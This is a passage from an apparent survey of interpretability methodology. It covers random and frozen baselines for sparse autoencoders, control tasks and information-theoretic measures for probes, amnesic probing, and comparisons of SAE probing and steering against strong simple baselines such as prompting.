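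where u is perpendicular to r and training is free to choose it. If u points along a feature of the network, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can thus be some 30 times better aligned with a feature than a random one, without breaking the rule.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) later confirmed that the strictness of the rule matters. In an evaluation based on removing latents, a trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19, and the result changed with the similarity limit.

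The choice of task also matters, because at least one causal test separates learned directions from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". When researchers tried to control the model's answer by changing a few latents, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

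### Recovering planted features

Scores on a real language model are hard to interpret because nobody knows which features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each data point as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is a direction, bᵢ is 1 if that feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at a time. In the *constant-probability* setting, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the *variable-probability* setting, the probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, because a few features of real language models are common and most are rare.

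Korznikov and colleagues set up the test to favor the SAEs, giving their dictionaries exactly 3,200 latents and setting the target L0 to 20, the true value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs mix features together when L0 is set incorrectly, but that can't explain the result here.

A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. With 3,200 random latents, the chance of recovering a given feature is less than one in ten billion.

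| Architecture | Recovered, constant probability | Recovered, variable probability |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 1 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

Matryoshka is a variant of BatchTopK that arranges its latents in a hierarchy. In the variable setting, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features. In the constant setting, they explained about 67% and recovered almost none of the features.

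The earlier example with x = (2, 2) shows how this can happen. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an SAE that uses the single direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs x with a smaller penalty than if it used both features. But that direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to each true feature, so the SAE recovers neither.

The task was possible, since TopK found nearly all the features in the constant setting with the same data, dictionary size and target L0 as the others. This surprised Korznikov and colleagues, who suggest that TopK's simpler selection rule may be more stable on such data. They doubt that the success carries over to real models, because on Gemma the frozen versions of TopK again came close to the trained one.

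That last finding also suggests that TopK can learn true features, at least in simple data. If it learned some on Gemma too, the standard scores didn't show it.

The artificial data did not include correlations between features, which real features probably have. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations would hardly help SAEs that already fail without them. They later tested the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that includes correlated features. The similarity between a true feature and its closest latent averaged 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on k, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three. All four explained at least 77% of the variance.

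### From faulting SAEs to faulting the scores

The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of true features and concluded that they "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of the ICML version, from later that year, says that three out of four architectures recovered 7–9% (the exception is TopK) and concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The Gemma experiments and their headline numbers are the same in both versions. The conclusion changed partly in emphasis, since an online summary accompanying the first abstract had already called the metrics too weak.

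Heap and colleagues also narrowed their claim. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and it suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The title now refers to the metrics instead, and the later text states that the result does not imply that SAEs trained on real models fail to learn meaningful features.

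The later versions are better supported. As with BERT and sentiment, equal scores for trained and random systems don't show that the trained one learned nothing. Only the experiment with planted features is direct evidence against SAEs, and that evidence is limited to three architectures on artificial data.

Still, these scores are now much weaker evidence that SAEs find a model's true features. That claim needs other support, and the follow-up work from 2026 is mixed.

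Some of the evidence favours SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) concluded that an SAE's decoder directions are a poor dictionary on their own but a good starting point for an older, slower method of learning one. Starting from a TopK decoder, that method initially scored 0.87 for matching the true features and reached 0.94 within five rounds. Starting from random directions, it initially scored 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Both starting points led to the same final result, so the SAE saved time but found nothing the older method would have missed. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, used a random dictionary as a control. In one comparison, 107 SAE features gave better results than the 107 random directions with the largest weights.

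If SAEs find a model's true features, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should find similar ones. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* tested this with limited computing power and found that the similarity between the two SAEs' dictionaries could be within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries, even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

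Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent that is active on a sentence stays active when the sentence is rephrased. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced reconstruction error but also lowered rare latents' chance of staying active from about 65% to 50%. When more latents can be active at once, many only just rank in the top k, and a slight change in wording pushes them out. Choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have made these latents less reliable.

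### Running the baselines routinely

The current version of Korznikov and colleagues' paper includes a short protocol for anyone who uses the standard scores to argue that a new SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score all four on the metrics used in the argument.
3. Repeat with several random seeds if possible.
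4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

A program can do all of this if it has the network, the training text and the code for the scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Nine runs of all four versions would take about 430 processor-hours, which is manageable for a company but a lot for a student. The program could also score a fully random dictionary to estimate the chance level, which is much faster because it needs no training.

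People still have to choose the similarity limit and decide whether random networks keep the trained embeddings. A limit of 0.8 allows a good deal of learning, and a stricter one would make the trained SAE look better by comparison. Heap and colleagues also had to notice that their random networks' latents mostly activated on single tokens before they could think of measuring entropy.

Related tools need their own null models. *Transcoders*, for example, learn to imitate what a layer computes, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, and describe designing suitable random baselines for them as an open challenge.

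## Control tasks for probes

The probe on the randomized BERT predicted sentiment although the network had learned nothing. A probe that tells nouns from verbs may likewise rely on something simpler than grammar, such as the identity of each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested how much a probe can do by itself by keeping the network unchanged and replacing the labels with meaningless ones.

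### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the activations for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. The control task works like this:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using each tag about as often as the real annotations do.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has the tag drawn for it. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective in every sentence.
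4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the new labels.
5. Subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

Each word has to keep the same tag wherever it occurs. If every occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and a probe that could memorize a lot would score as badly as one that could memorize almost nothing. With fixed tags, a probe can succeed by recognizing the word and remembering its tag, and grammar doesn't help. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

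### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that combine each word with its context. They compared linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have hidden layers of neurons in between. These are some of the results for tagging from ELMo's first layer, in percent:

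| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Without dropout, the linear probe and the large MLP are 0.1 points apart on the real tags, but selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for the linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP scores nearly as high on the random control tags as on the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe can memorize a lot too.

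*Dropout* switches off random neurons or inputs during training. It was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the MLP taggers. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. Using less training data or penalizing large weights also helped, though only at some settings.

A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of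 −0.7. The three control rules may be easier to learn than English grammar, which is a reason not to compare selectivity across tasks. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may still be the right choice here, since it finds information about syntax that the bilinear probe misses.

Selectivity also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity seems to be easier to read from the first layer, which may explain the probe's slightly higher accuracy there. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative explanation and don't claim to have settled which layer represents parts of speech better.

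Another test used an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. An MLP probe scored 97.1% on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training the layer had added nothing. But selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, got a result that control tasks have trouble explaining. They studied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and did without a separate classifier. Instead they trained a prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the sentence, that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. They compared this with ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and one with random weights:

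| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, random | Random tags, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by comparison with a random network, because its accuracy on real tags with that network is 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag.

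If control accuracy measured only how much a probe can memorize, it should be about the same on both networks, but for prompting it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. This is likely because the probe has to recognize a word to predict its random tag, and a trained model makes words easy to recognize. High control accuracy can therefore reflect the model as well as the probe.

Prompting's failure on a random network doesn't prove that it is the best method. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix works by adjusting GPT-2's own computation, which a random network may not allow. If so, prompting would fail on a random network however much it could learn by itself.

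### The case for using the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think that choosing a weaker probe is a mistake. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss is never below it, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, finding the information and learning the task are the same thing, so researchers should use the best probe they can train.

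They also object to the control task itself. A lookup table solves it as well as anything can, so selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though much of knowing a language is memorizing its words.

Their alternative is to keep the real labels and simplify the activations. If c(R) keeps only the word's identity, the gain from context is H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R). For English, they estimated that 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText, which represents a word the same way in every sentence, and 0.23 bits with BERT. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and shows that the probes were far from perfect. Still, the small gains support Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that a tagger can achieve most of its accuracy by recognizing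 words. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent, as long as the control is random.

Taken literally, the definition implies that probes can't reveal anything about a model. BERT almost certainly produces different activations for different sentences, so in principle someone could recover each sentence from its activations. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should study how *easily* a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease of extraction.

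### Measuring ease in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure it. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a model. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
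2. Both train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next batch. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1.
4. They retrain on everything sent and continue with larger batches until Bob has all the tags.

The total is the *description length*. It is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. Voita and Titov also used a second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two methods gave similar results.

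With the second method, an MLP on ELMo's first layer needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Its accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5% and 91.9%. Sending the tags without a model would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still took more kilobits (267 against 163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these embeddings, and the real tags had the shorter description in all ten, even though their accuracy was higher in only two.

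The method is less sensitive to the choice of probe, so it partly answers the complaint about selectivity. But a result of 85 kilobits is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Voita and Titov still used control tasks and random networks as baselines.

### Readable but unused

A probe can easily read a property from a model's activations even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting properties from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe did meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

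Probes on BERT could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting this information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% without phrase starts and 94.3% without phrase ends. In a harder version, where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

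Deletion needs its own control, because removing any directions could hurt performance. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions for fine-grained parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%, so word prediction seemed to depend heavily on parts of speech.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and got a different result for the control. It deleted 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but deleting 765 random directions instead lowered it to 4.9%. Mean projection, which removes only one direction per tag, or 45 in all, lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions barely changed it. BERT does seem to use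 parts of speech, but deleting them lowers accuracy by about 29 points, rather than the 82 the original experiment suggested.

Finding no damage is also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to produce the same behavior. The survey recommends that probing studies report a control task, use the simplest adequate probe and test separately whether the model uses what the probe finds.

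### Matching the control to the shortcut

That advice doesn't specify which labels to randomize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) shows how much the choice matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step on 25 tasks. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the activations into a separate run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the answer would be correct.

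They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the LLaMA probes averaged 0.836. But in earlier work, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), copies from early in the reasoning had succeeded more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating a token's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

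- The *origin control* gives each position one random label, shared by every question. It is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of words. The LLaMA control probes averaged 0.615, for a selectivity of 0.221.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the tokens at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. The control probes averaged 0.552, for a selectivity of 0.284.

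An ordinary shuffle, which mixes the labels from all positions, would not have revealed the shortcut. Suppose half of the tokens are early and half are late, and copying succeeds for 30% of the early ones and 10% of the late ones. A probe that only distinguishes early from late has an AUROC of 0.66. After an ordinary shuffle, both halves have a success rate of about 20%, so the control probe scores 0.5 and the original probe appears to have a selectivity of 0.16. If the researcher instead shuffles within each half, the rates stay at 30% and 10%, the control probe also scores 0.66, and selectivity is zero.

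In the real experiment, position explained only a little of the probes' success. All 50 probes, one for each task and model, beat the within-position control, though Qwen's probe for causal judgments did so by just 0.042. The probes may still use other shortcuts. For example, some questions may be easier than others at every position, and a probe that detected easy questions would beat both controls. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that.

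Other recent studies vary in how carefully they match the control to the claim:

- *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies tasks with a label at every position of a sequence, and swaps whole series of labels between sequences. This preserves what position alone can predict. On one task its control probes scored about 24%, which is the baseline for position, and the real probes scored 100%.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses an ordinary shuffle on probes that predict correctness in medical question answering. AUROC fell from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.49, and the paper concludes that the probe was not reading spurious structure. The shuffle can't support that. If correctness went along with, say, shorter questions, shuffling would have broken that link too.
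- *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims less for its shuffle, only that it checks the association between labels and activations. It tests for clues in the wording separately, with a classifier that sees nothing but short strings of characters from the text.

When someone guesses the right shortcut, controlling for it can sharply reduce a probe's accuracy. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They fell to chance after information about the question's source, the number of answer options and the response's length was removed from the activations. But if each type of reasoning comes from its own dataset, removing the source also removes any real difference between the types. Length alone can be a strong clue. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning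 Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs.

### What a script can do

Shuffling labels, retraining a probe and subtracting one score from another are easy to automate. A script needs the activations, the labels, the code that trains the probe and a variable, such as position, so that it can shuffle labels only among examples with the same value of that variable. The script could also try every variable in the dataset, which would have found the position shortcut without anyone suspecting it.

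A script can only test variables that somebody has recorded. Hewitt and Liang had to notice that a probe could rely on word identity instead of grammar, and Mehrafarin and Konstas knew about position from an earlier experiment. Some variables also make bad controls. If nearly every group contains a single example, shuffling within groups changes almost nothing, and a sound probe will seem to fail. The same happens if the variable is another name for the property. For example, film reviews often come with star ratings, and shuffling sentiment labels within each rating would leave most of them unchanged. The script would then report a selectivity near zero for a good sentiment probe, unless someone had specified that a star rating isn't a shortcut.

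## Comparing a method with strong simple baselines

A probe can far outperform its control task and still be a poor choice for practical use. For example, a probe on a language model's activations is unnecessary for sorting film reviews if counting words like "awful" works just as well. To show that a method is useful, researchers have to compare it with simpler methods, and the result depends on how good those methods are and how carefully the researchers set them up.

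A fair comparison works like this:

1. Fix the task, the data and the score in advance.
2. Give every method the same training examples, and try about as many settings for each.
3. Set some of the training examples aside as *validation data*. Use them to choose each method's settings, then to choose the best method.
4. Score that choice on *test data* that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Take the new method out of the collection, repeat steps 3 and 4, and subtract. The difference is what the new method adds.

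A head-to-head comparison leaves out step 5. But a method that does worse than the baselines on average can still be useful if it does better on certain tasks and those tasks can be identified from validation data.

### The quiver of arrows

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to SAEs and called it the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods available to someone who needs a classifier, and the SAE is a new arrow.

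They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token in layer 20. Five baselines used these activations directly, with ten settings each:

- logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe;
- logistic regression on the main principal components only;
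- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron with one to three hidden layers.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. If each latent stands for a concept, limiting the probe to these latents should help it ignore irrelevant patterns.

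With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding SAE probes to the quiver slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues weren't surprised, since an SAE loses some of the information in the activations and a probe with plenty of data needs little help. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

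- *Scarce data*: they trained on as few as 2 examples.
- *Class imbalance*: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- *Label noise*: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- *Distribution shift*: for eight tasks, they tested the probes on altered examples, such as texts in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain under any of these conditions, and under distribution shift they often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. Tests on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, also showed no average gain with plentiful, scarce, imbalanced or noisy data. Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion that year about detecting harmful intent in prompts.

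Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression when labels were flipped or the test set was shifted, because the validation data then didn't resemble the test data and so weren't useful.

The design had some biases that partly cancel out. Offering several SAE probes at once hurts the SAEs because it gives the selection step more chances to pick one that did well by luck. Using layer 20 throughout also hurts them, because it was the best layer for the baselines. But Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which should have helped the SAEs. When they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without any selection step, the SAEs still lost.

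### The attention-pooled baseline

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. For each latent, they took the highest activation across all the tokens in a text, a step known as max-pooling, instead of using only the last token. This suits SAEs because one high value can show that a concept came up somewhere in the text. For their baseline, they max-pooled the raw activations, although there is little reason to expect a single number in an activation vector to mean anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly.

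They ran their own multi-token comparison on a random sample of tasks:

| Tokens used by SAE probes | Tokens used by baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last or all, chosen on validation data | Last or all, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The 19.6% looked promising, but the SAE probes had the whole text to work with while the baselines had a single token. For the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues built an *attention-pooled* probe, which learns two vectors, q and v. If x_t is the activation vector at token t, the probe's score for the text is

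Σ a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q).

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines which feature the probe measures at each token. Suppose a text has three tokens, with x · q equal to 0, 3 and 0, and x · v equal to 1, 4 and −1. The weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the score is 3.6, whereas a plain average of the x · v values would be 1.3. The probe can therefore detect a single relevant word in a long text.

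With this baseline, the SAE win rate fell by more than half. It was still above 2.2%, but the difference may reflect very few tasks. The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets, which could not produce these exact percentages. They would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

### Other results that disappeared

Subhash and Josh, the paper's lead authors, had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines. In their blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

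SAEs seemed to help on some very noisy datasets when Kantamneni and Engels took the highest test score across all methods. When they chose the method on validation data instead, they could not reliably tell which would do better, and they concluded that the apparent wins were probably due to chance.

If only the highest test score counts, a new method can never look harmful, because adding a number to a list cannot lower the maximum. Suppose an SAE probe and a baseline both have a true score of 0.80, and their test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The higher of the two will average about 0.817, so the SAE probe will seem to add 0.017. With ten equally good methods, the highest score will average about 0.846. Users cannot get this gain in practice, because they have to choose a method before knowing the right answers.

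Another false lead came from a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. An ordinary logistic regression probe revealed the same flaw, although finding it had seemed to require an SAE. Neel Nanda, the paper's senior author, suggested computing the probe's dot product with the activations of tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Over 2.8 million tokens, the highest scores were mostly on punctuation.

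SAEs kept some advantages. Existing tools made the latents much quicker to inspect, and Nanda's check might miss a flaw that is only the second or third most important clue. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both a latent and an ordinary probe flagged "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels as grammatical. But on sentences where at least two of three language models disagreed with the dataset's label, the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe.

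### Whether an ideal SAE would have won

A commenter on the post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe in this comparison. Suppose an SAE recovered every feature that the model represents at layer 20. If the model represented a headline's prominence only at some other layer, or not at all, no latent at layer 20 would stand for it. An ordinary probe could still do fairly well by combining many directions that are each weakly related to the answer, but an SAE probe with 16 latents could not. The SAE probe would also struggle with a concept made up of many small features.

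The commenter suggested that the quiver include every method at a range of layers. Someone replied that it would be surprising if this made a big difference, but conceded that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes. SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-9B are already public, so the experiment would mostly take computing time.

If the objection is right, the results still matter to anyone who wants a classifier, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a model's true features. Someone replying earlier in the same thread accepted that the results matter little to people who only want SAEs for discovering features nobody has thought to look for, and called for practical tasks that would show such discoveries are valuable. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

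### Steering compared with writing a prompt

People also hoped to steer models by strengthening the SAE latent for a concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and 500 concepts per task. The concepts came from existing labels for SAE latents, and each had 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept.

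The main contenders were:

- *prompting*, in which another language model writes an instruction to include the concept;
- *finetuning*, which trains the model further on the examples, often through small additions such as LoRA (extra weight matrices) or LoReFT (learned edits to the activations);
- *difference in means*, which steers along the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it;
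- *ReFT-r1*, a new method by Wu and colleagues that uses the examples to learn a single direction for both detecting and steering;
- the SAE latent whose label matches the concept.

A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for relevance to the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that repeats the concept fluently but ignores the instruction is rated 2, 0 and 2 and scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

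Steering also needs a strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. They ran a separate test of whether each method could detect a concept in a text. These are the averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
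| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, while the SAE scored 0.191 and 0.140. Full finetuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to run it only on the smaller model, with 20 concepts.

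A strong baseline for one task can be very weak for another. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. If Wu and colleagues had compared SAEs only with probes, SAEs would have looked like a good way to steer. Word counts reached 0.914 on detection without using the model's activations, which is a reason to be cautious about the detection scores. A language model wrote the positive examples, and it tends to use telltale words.

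Wu and colleagues accept that SAEs did badly partly because of the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

### When the tested method is set up too weakly

A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on how the latent changes the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that the two often differ. One latent in Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying another latent produced fluent sentences about hair.

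They proposed an *output score* to find latents of the second kind:

1. List the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, according to the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions.
2. Amplify the latent while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience,".
3. Measure how probable the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes.

Selecting latents by output score takes only one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. On the two AxBench layers of Gemma-2-9B, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 had average steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470. For the same layers, AxBench reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs and 0.630 and 0.401 for ReFT-r1.

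The filter explains only part of this improvement. Without it, Arad and colleagues' runs already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Their runs also differed from AxBench's in the instructions, the language model used as judge and the order of averaging. AxBench computes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating across answers first. For example, two answers rated 2, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 2 both score 0 under the AxBench method, so their average is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than the AxBench method.

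The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the AxBench scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. Anyone who wants to steer towards an excluded concept would have to use something else. Arad and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the choice of latent matters, but not that SAEs rank above difference in means or alongside ReFT-r1.

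In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem across 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between an SAE's auto-interpretability score and its steering score. This means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by 52.52% on average over selection by output score. However, their procedure tries several groups of latents for each SAE and keeps the best one, which can produce a gain by luck.

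In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published the most direct reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*. They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They counted a latent as predicting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in a post, and they matched each latent with the tags it predicted best. After dropping rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum.

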